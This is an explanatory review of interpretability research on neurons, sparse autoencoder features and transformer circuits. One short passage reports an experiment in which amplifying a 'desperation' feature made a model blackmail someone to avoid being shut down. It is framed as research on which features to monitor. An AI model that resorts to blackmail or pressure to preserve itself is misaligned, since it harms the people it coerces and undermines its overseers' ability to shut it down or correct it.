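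Much of the field then turned to sparse autoencoders, which replace the neurons with a larger set of learned units. In the summer of 2026, the usual view was still that neurons are polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) described a transformer's neurons this way, with each activation contributing to several features in a way that depends on the context.

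### Ninety per cent of poles

Cammarata's essay appeared two months later. He had helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons, and he now argued that he and his colleagues had misread them.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the researcher's interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This could be tested by showing the model a V shape with no cat or car in the picture. If he is right, it should excite the neuron, just as artificial curves excited the curve detectors.

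The other example matters more, because the idea of superposition started with it. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 that feeds into a set of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. *Zoom In* (Olah et al.) presented this as the network storing "car" in the spare capacity of its dog neurons. This is storage only if some later neuron recovers "car" from the combination. Cammarata reports that none does, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

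Cammarata also retrained the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the number of neurons and the training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as many kinds of car, and in larger versions these categories split into particular cars. If networks combine unrelated things when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have had many neurons that did so. This is the best evidence in the essay because he varied network size, which should distinguish the two explanations. However, it comes from an image classifier, and a language model has far more to represent.

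Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, though many of these also have minor functions close to it. About 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2 to 4%.

The estimate that 90% of poles have one main job doesn't mean that 90% of neurons do, because each neuron has two poles. A neuron that fires positively for legal contracts and negatively for recipes would count as two clean poles, while the raters of 2023 might have called it polysemantic. Counting by pole is still reasonable, because the two signs have opposite effects on the residual stream. The models and tools have also changed since 2023. Running the new tools on the old models would show how much of the rise from 1.7% comes from better tools and how much from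 networks that are easier to read.

It is harder to say what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might list two unrelated jobs, while someone who had watched it develop would see one job with an offshoot. The answer also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly for voyages in general and for steam engines, and anyone who includes those activations will find more jobs.

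Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with these choices, and he doesn't think much depends on it. He thinks the important question is why several inputs share a neuron. If they share it because they are related, a researcher who knows some of them can often guess the rest, but if the network grouped them arbitrarily, each one will be a surprise. This seems right, but the argument then depends entirely on judging which inputs are related, and people are good at finding connections. Cats and cars have a V shape in common, and a rater who tried hard enough could probably connect cars with teapots. A useful check is to hide some artificial mixtures among the neurons that raters see, each combining the top examples of two unrelated neurons. If raters find "one main job" in the mixtures too, the percentage reflects the raters' judgement more than the network.

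Reactions to the essay were mixed. According to the same news summary, one researcher called it the year's most important AI paper, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because someone can know what most of a model's individual parts represent and still understand very little of what the model does with them.

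Cammarata also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools, which potential customers will find more attractive if they believe that networks are readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during them. But the essay also undercuts part of Goodfire's earlier case, because the company had presented sparse autoencoders as a way to resolve superposition, as Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes. Evidence from outside the company is a better answer to worries about bias. Arora and colleagues, at the research group Transluce and Stanford, had already found that circuits built from neurons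 can be as small as those built from a sparse autoencoder's units.

### How many neurons a token needs

Potts's complaint was stronger in October than a month later, when Goodfire published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a learned router selects a few of them for each token.

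They first asked how many neurons a model can do without. On every forward pass, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the activations of the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss was 2.0 to begin with, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would give the correct token about 6% less probability on average. That is small for most purposes, though the model could still do much worse on a few tokens.

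If researchers can discard most weak activations, they mainly need to explain the strong ones. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's firings by the earlier neurons that drove them and the later neurons that used the result, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. An appendix describes an exception, a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

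They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's activations token by token from its description. When the team put these predictions in place of the ablated neuron, they undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
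- Agents used the description to write new text, and some of it excited the neurons more than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "something about geography" would rule out most random text. The second is more demanding because the description has to produce numbers that the rest of the network can use. If it missed one of the neuron's common roles, the network would perform worse. However, the second test covers only strong activations, which are the ones the team expected to be describable.

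The sparsity result came from a single model, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which run the same MLP on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and looked for the smallest number of neurons that stayed within it. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons in the models grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token went up:

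| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are evidence against the idea that few neurons matter at a time. Someone who read one neuron description per second would need more than three days to read about the neurons that matter for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. A fifth of the neurons is also well above 10%, which would be a reasonable limit for calling a network causally sparse. Whether each neuron has one job is still an open question, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

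The number of neurons actually needed is probably somewhat lower. The study kept the neurons with the strongest activations, which aren't always those with the largest effect on the output, so a better selection might need fewer. Larger models also have a lower loss, which makes a 2.9% limit stricter in absolute terms. Neither point seems likely to account for a twentyfold increase.

The study also gives reasons to be careful with Goodfire's 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, an MLP that runs on every token, untouched. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active ones, although inneratom-ai found that 12% is enough if all the neurons are ranked together. Mixture-of-experts neurons may also look more selective than they are. In two such models, they seemed unusually selective when inneratom-ai tested them only on the tokens the router sent them. They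 seemed almost as selective when the study sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not be true of the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions in unfamiliar situations, and asks how the neuron descriptions would hold up on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The Jennifer Aniston problem applies here too, because a description can be accurate for 10 billion tokens of ordinary text and still omit what the neuron does on the strange inputs that safety researchers care about most.

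### What a neuron adds

The usual evidence for polysemantic neurons was a list of inputs that made them fire. A month after Goodfire's first essay, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026), instead examined what each neuron contributes to the model's output.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An existing automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

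Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read a neuron's output vector. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text, which gives a fixed translation from a vector in the middle of the network to the words it tends to promote. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) caution in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy values from some positions corrupt the average, and they have built an improved version. Shone and Dunlap also checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

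They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, which addresses an older worry that each layer might have its own code. The 1% figure can be reconciled with what Turner and colleagues at the same company wrote, because they were writing about features in general, and a neuron can contribute to several related features without ever adding two unrelated concepts.

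The John neuron has a single function when judged by its effect on the model's output, but it responds to at least two topics, so a detector for password cracking built on it would also fire on text about the Bible. Both descriptions are correct, and a claim that a neuron "means" something should specify whether it refers to what the neuron does or what activates it. Some neurons do work well enough as detectors. Shone and Dunlap's companion piece reports that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search.

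Their third result was that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This fits the first expectation that comes with the word "neuron", that individual neurons are readable, but not the second, that a fact has its own grandmother cell.

It also suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without any neuron having unrelated meanings. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a combination of units represents something and each unit keeps its own meaning. A neuron for France, one for capitals and one for the present day could together represent Paris, and each could also be used in thousands of other facts. A thousand neurons can form about 166 million combinations of three.

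Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Two of her reasons are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 MLP neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. Even if each neuron had a single clear function, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to one another.

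## Feature

When neurons turned out to be polysemantic, many researchers kept looking for a network's basic units of meaning and called those units features. Someone who hears that a model has a feature for deception will probably infer that the feature is atomic (it contains no smaller features), that it belongs on one correct list of features, and that the network uses it to compute. Researchers have shown that some features affect what a model does. The evidence that features are atomic, or that one correct list exists, is weaker, and some apparent evidence comes from the design of the tool used to find them.

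### Content and vehicle

"The network has a dog feature" can mean that the network represents the property of being a dog, or that some part of the network responds to dogs. Philosophers call the thing represented the content and the internal part that represents it the vehicle. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers often conflate the two.

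The field's founding papers use "feature" for both vehicles and contents, and the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects several examples. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which must mean vehicles, since no weight connects one property of a dog to another. They also describe neurons that recognise dog-related features, which must mean contents. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, but they also call curve detectors a feature.

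The ambiguity of "feature" can make a weak inference sound safe. Suppose a researcher reports: "We found a deception feature. It was active in this conversation. So the model was being deceptive." In the first two sentences, the feature is something inside the model, such as a direction in the residual stream, but the conclusion is about what it represents. The same feature might also be active when the model summarises a spy novel.

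Keeping the senses apart lets researchers ask separately what the model represents and which parts represent it. A behavioural test could show that a model keeps track of the user's language without showing which parts do so. Williams and colleagues add, following the philosopher David Chalmers, that what the model represents might be an object, a property or a whole proposition. A list of active features can hide this difference. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" might activate the same features for dogs, men and biting, so the list wouldn't show who bit whom.

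Some parts of a model may not represent anything in the input. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) gives the example of a counter in a program's loop, which the program needs but which stands for nothing the user typed. A researcher who looked only at which texts activate such a part would have trouble understanding it.

### Five working definitions

Researchers use at least five definitions of a feature:

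| A feature is... | Sense | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| a neuron | Vehicle | Some neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| a linear direction in activation space | Vehicle | There are infinitely many directions, and most mean nothing to anyone |
| an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | Vehicle | The entries change with the autoencoder's settings |
| a node in a circuit | Usually vehicle | The researcher chooses what counts as a node |
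| a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron | Content | Nobody can check it by studying only the network at hand |

Elhage and colleagues suggested the last of these. Smith points out that it makes sense only if the world contains such properties and a large enough network would give each its own unit. It also doesn't specify how large the network must be. A bigger network might replace one neuron for cars with separate neurons for particular kinds of car, and it isn't obvious where that would stop.

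Other definitions are deliberately neutral about meaning. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a layer's representation, and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. This avoids assuming that features are meaningful, but it also removes most of what excites people about a claim to have found one.

Smith also separates a weak and a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent things as directions. The weak version, which he considers well supported, is that many properties of the input have a direction. The strong version is that the network does nothing except manipulate such directions. Thousands of examples of the weak version wouldn't establish the strong one, because a network's behavior could also reflect knowledge that has no direction of its own. For example, a network might always move a chess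 knight correctly by using many small heuristics, none of which represents the rule.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of the features that researchers have catalogued in language models are entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE takes an activation vector *x* with *n* numbers and computes a longer list *f* with *m* numbers, one for each dictionary entry. It then tries to rebuild *x* from the list:

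f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ makes negative values zero, so an entry is either inactive or positive. Each column of W_dec is an entry's direction, and x̂ is a sum of these directions, weighted by how active the entries are, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, often the sum of the activations, penalizes using many entries at once, so a larger λ makes the SAE use fewer. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* most active entries on each input.

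An SAE's output is sparse because engineers design it to be. If the limit *k* is 32, at most 32 entries are active at any token, whatever the network is doing. This does not show that the network uses only 32 concepts at a time. The informative measurements are how much reconstruction error remains at a given sparsity and whether the model still works when the reconstruction replaces its real activations.

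The penalty can also change which entries the SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. A larger SAE could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time.

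Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and both have an activation of 1. With two entries, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The two directions sum to a vector of length √2, so a single "blue square" entry of length 1 would have an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the lower penalty favours the combined entry.

In this example, the network computes with one variable for colour and one for shape, which later layers can read separately. The SAE's features do not match these variables. The difference would show up on unfamiliar inputs. If the SAE's training data contained no green triangles, it would have no feature for them, while the network could still answer questions about their colour and shape.

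### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether real SAEs behave like this. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and they looked for such a set in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, on the same layer.

To test for completeness, they moved entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If an entry carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, adding it should reduce the reconstruction error. If it duplicates something already there, the error should increase, because the SAE now counts the same information twice. An entry's closest match in the smaller SAE was a good guide to which would happen. Entries whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every existing one tended to help. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical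 directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest entries in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activated this entry, the smaller SAE's error rose by about twice as much as the larger one's. So the smaller SAE was missing things, not just describing them more coarsely.

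To test whether an SAE's dictionary entries can be broken into smaller parts, the team trained a second SAE on the first one's entries. This meta-SAE had to rebuild the direction of each of the 49,152 entries from a few of its own 2,304. It rebuilt the direction for Einstein from entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the original entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

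That is good evidence that the parts are related to the whole, but weaker evidence that the network builds its representation of Einstein from them. The meta-SAE used an average of four parts per entry and accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. A network might also place Einstein's direction near those of other scientists simply because it uses them in similar ways. A more direct test would be to remove the "German" part and see whether the model stops identifying Einstein as German but still identifies him as a physicist.

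The entries an SAE learns also depend on the random numbers from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only these numbers. They paired up the entries of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the entries matched closely both in what activates them and in the direction they write. Only 30% were shared for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries per SAE, and 42% for a smaller model, Pythia 160M. After training nine SAEs on Pythia, they found that about 35% of a typical SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

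Many of these unshared entries had good descriptions, so one can't dismiss them as noise. But the result depends on the type of SAE. SAEs trained with the sum-of-activations penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small SAEs trained with that penalty had found over 90% agreement. Part of the instability therefore comes from the SAEs and is little evidence about the network.

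### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best recent case for a single list of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most *K* of *M* atoms, and that the inputs are varied enough to cover every combination of atoms. They prove that any dictionary with fewer than *M* entries that describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* entries at once. No other dictionary with *M* entries can describe every input using only *K* entries at a time, so in that sense the list is unique.

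Their intuition is about vocabulary. Someone who saw a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent one word for the pair. But that word would be awkward for describing a tree in a field, so a good vocabulary would have separate words for trees and sidewalks.

The combined entry was more efficient in the blue square example because the activations there vary differently. If blue and square are always either fully on or fully off, one direction can describe the pair exactly.

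If a shape can be strongly blue but only vaguely square, the strengths of the two properties vary independently, and one direction can't capture both. Peng and colleagues' proof requires this independence, and nobody knows how often it occurs in language.

The team acknowledges that the proof also doesn't show that atoms exist, so they tested the theory's predictions. If atoms are real, a small SAE should find the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep them and add rarer ones. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a close match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation,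 mostly gave no matches and never more than 15%.

They also offer an explanation for feature splitting, in which a broad entry in a small SAE is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger SAE. As the SAE grew, an entry for words beginning with "a" missed more of those words, and entries for "ab" and "ap" covered some of them instead. The broad entry's coverage recovered in still larger SAEs. This drop in coverage disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs to use more entries at once, which suggests that too strict a sparsity limit had caused it.

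These results are compatible with much of the evidence for instability. Seventy per cent of 4,096 entries is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Dictionaries could share a stable core of common features and also contain many rarer ones that depend on the settings. Peng and colleagues studied only embedding models, so someone still needs to repeat the test inside a model that writes text. Even a perfectly stable list of features might reflect regularities in language that any method would find, whether or not the network relies on them.

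### Features in random networks

Researchers can test whether SAE features reflect what a network has learned by looking for them in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they also gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

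They then sampled 100 entries from each SAE and had a language model describe them. A model scored each description by judging whether it fitted the tokens highlighted in a set of passages. The control scored close to chance. But in many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

A network with random weights still gives the word "dog" the same starting vector every time, and its layers preserve some of that pattern. An SAE can therefore learn an entry that responds to "dog". That entry has recognisable content and can be described accurately, even though the network does not use it.

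Another measurement did separate the networks. For each entry, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t* of the vocabulary. The entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

is 0 if the entry responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low. So training does produce features that random networks lack, but a high average score for descriptions isn't evidence that a researcher has found them. Comparing the score with that of a random network should be routine.

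### Days of the week

Defining a feature as a neuron, a direction or an SAE entry assumes that it is one-dimensional, with a single number for how strongly it is present. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for exceptions. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude would be independent parts, and dog breeds, if each has its own direction, would be parts that never occur together.

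Grouping similar SAE entries from GPT-2 into clusters revealed that the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, as did the months. An SAE describes such a circle with many entries that point to different parts of it, because using two coordinates at once would incur a larger penalty. It would therefore list many features where the network may have a single two-dimensional one.

The team then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. If the days are numbered α = 0 to 6, the position of a day on the circle is

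(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Researchers moved the model's representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as patching the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, about as many as it would by guessing. A model can therefore have a representation without being able to use it for a task.

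Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, later asked whether the positions between two days on the circle mean anything. When they moved the representation steadily around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had seen "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but for clock times they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving along the circle also had almost no effect on which hour the model predicted.

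The network may not do the arithmetic on the circle either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama works out four months after March by representing the sum, 7, in the same base-10 format that it uses for ordinary addition, and then converting the result to a month. This is consistent with the earlier patching experiment, which replaced the starting day and showed that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that they add by moving around it. A network can thus "use" a feature at one step of a calculation and not at another.

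### Which features steer a model

An experiment from Anthropic shows that a feature's description may reveal little about its effects. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and studied the active features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what the MLPs add to the residual stream. Two of these features looked almost the same. Both responded to text about green and directly promoted words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

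To find out why, the team looked at which later features each one influenced, and found that the model could use both, but for different questions. The feature that had no effect was connected to features for hex codes, the strings programmers use to specify colours. When the team asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

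To see whether this generalises, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored each ranking as

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the words that the feature promotes lowered it to 0.446, and adding its later connections as well lowered it to 0.355. The team describes the work as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. They also chose features that looked alike, which makes the usual descriptions seem less useful than they would be for a typical feature.

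The same problem arises with features that matter for safety. The team tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail when the team strengthened it. Its connections suggested that it concerned acting on desperation, whereas the others seemed to concern talking about it. The label "desperation feature" alone wouldn't have been enough to tell which one to monitor.

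In small models, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in a particular grammatical task, though the texts that activated them most suggested something narrower. Both descriptions could be right, because the same feature can play different roles in different contexts. Smith concludes from cases like this that a feature's meaning is its use in the network.

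### Useful without being unique

Features can still be useful. Chemists have more than one definition of an acid. Under one, an acid gives up a proton, and under another it accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride is an acid only under the second, but both definitions predict reactions, and chemists still treat acidity as real. Leask and colleagues take a similar view of SAEs and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

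Even the combined "blue square" entries could help with testing. Software testers often divide possible inputs into cases and check one example of each. If a network treats all blue squares alike, nine entries for coloured shapes give a tester nine cases to check, even though the network computes with colour and shape separately.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) also provides direct evidence that learned dictionaries help people. In three experiments, 481 participants looked at images that strongly activated a unit and tried to recognise the common pattern in new ones. They did better with dictionary entries than with neurons in both image classifiers tested, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This may not hold for language models, where recent work has found neurons to be more readable than researchers had thought.

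Researchers can also control a model without a unique list of its features. Williams and colleagues describe experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which shifting a model's activations along one direction made it treat false statements as true, and shifting them the opposite way made it treat true statements as false. This control is useful even if other descriptions of the same information are equally good. But earlier attempts to find a direction for truth had picked up on things that were correlated with truth in the training examples, and they failed on other kinds of statement. A feature that works on one set of prompts therefore needs testing on others, whatever researchers call it.

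The lack of a unique list matters most when a researcher wants to show that something is absent. An SAE entry that reliably makes a model lie is informative even if another SAE would have divided things differently. The researcher learns much less from finding no such entry, because another training run on the same data might have produced one.

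## Circuit

Researchers use the word "circuit" to describe how features affect one another, which a list of features doesn't show. The word suggests separate machinery with a few fixed parts. There is now good evidence that a small set of parts can control a narrow choice, such as whether a model continues with "is" or "are", but much less evidence that the other parts contribute nothing to that choice or that no other set would do as well.

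### From circuit board to subgraph

The amplifier in a radio is a circuit made of discrete components with fixed behaviour, so a 100-ohm resistor has the same resistance on any board. Signals travel along copper tracks, and two components with no track between them hardly affect each other. An engineer designed the amplifier to strengthen a signal, and it will still do that if someone cuts it out of the board and connects a battery, an input and a loudspeaker.

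*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are terms in the computation, such as neurons or attention heads, and whose edges are the interactions between them. It defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds that the subgraph should be minimal. Arora and colleagues let both the nodes and the edges depend on the input, so their circuits need not have fixed parts.

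A researcher also can't take the subgraph out of the model and run it alone. To test a circuit, researchers usually leave it inside the model and replace the output of every other node with an average. For the radio, this would mean leaving the amplifier on the board and holding everything else at its average voltage. If the amplifier still worked, that would show it didn't need the changing signals from the other components, but it might still need their steady voltages.

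### A shared bus

A transformer's residual stream is more like a computer bus than a set of separate wires. A bus is a group of wires that many devices share, so any of them can read what another puts there. Devices on a bus usually take turns, whereas a transformer's heads and MLPs add their outputs to a single sum that every later layer can read.

Whether one part affects another therefore depends on directions. Suppose a neuron writes along the vector *o* and a later neuron reads along the vector *r*. Leaving out normalisation and any layers in between, the strength of the connection is

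w = r · o

This is zero only if the two vectors are exactly at right angles. Researchers call *w* a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a separate number.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head can affect the query, key or value of any head in a later layer, which makes 28,512 possible edges between heads alone. A published diagram shows a few dozen at most. Researchers usually leave out an edge because they judged its influence too small on the inputs they tested, so a missing line does not imply that there is no connection, as it would on a circuit board.

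### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit *C*. Let *F(C)* be the model's average score on a task when everything outside *C* is ablated, meaning replaced by its average value. The score might be the output for the right answer minus the output for a wrong one. *F(M)* is the intact model's score, and *C*∖*K* is the circuit without the nodes in *K*.

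- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set *K* of nodes in *C*.
- **Minimality:** for every node *v* in *C*, there is a set *K* of other nodes in *C* for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Suppose a model contains two identical chains of nodes. It scores 4 if at least one chain works and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only chain 1 is faithful, since it also scores 4, but it isn't complete. If a researcher removes chain 1 from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 4 through chain 2. A circuit containing both chains is complete. It is also minimal, because once one chain is gone, removing any node from the other takes the score from 4 to 0.

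Completeness is hard to check, as a circuit of 26 nodes has about 67 million subsets. Arora and colleagues use the same word for an easier test. With F(∅) as the score when all the candidate nodes are ablated, they define

Faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The completeness score tests only whether ablating the whole circuit destroys the behaviour, so a circuit could pass and still respond differently from the model when a researcher removes some of the circuit's parts.

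### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed their tests on a task that became the field's standard example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two scores was 3.56.

To find the parts involved, the team worked backwards from the output using path patching, which is activation patching restricted to chosen routes. The researcher replaces a head's output with the same head's output on another sentence, but only in the input to one later component. Here the other sentence had the same structure but three unrelated names, so the patch removed the information about which name was repeated.

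1. The team patched each head's direct route to the output. Three heads in late layers raised the score for the right name most. They attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the team called them name movers.
2. It then patched the routes from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Four heads mattered. Without their signal, the name movers paid more attention to "John".
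3. It patched the routes into those four heads and found others that detect that "John" has appeared twice.

The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Together they find the names, rule out the repeated one and copy the one that is left. The circuit includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but the share falls to 1.1% when each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence, as the team did.

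The circuit reached 87% of the model's score, and every head in it made some difference, but it did poorly on completeness. Tests on randomly chosen subsets revealed little, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. This is partly because some heads take over when others are ablated. A smaller circuit that left out two of the seven classes of head was easier to show incomplete. It still came closer to the model's score than the full circuit, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

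The 26 heads also don't do the task by themselves. The team left all the MLPs running, and the model could not do the task when they ablated every MLP after the first layer.

Still, the explanation had some predictive value. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while with an extra sentence about John the rate was 0.4%. The team admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

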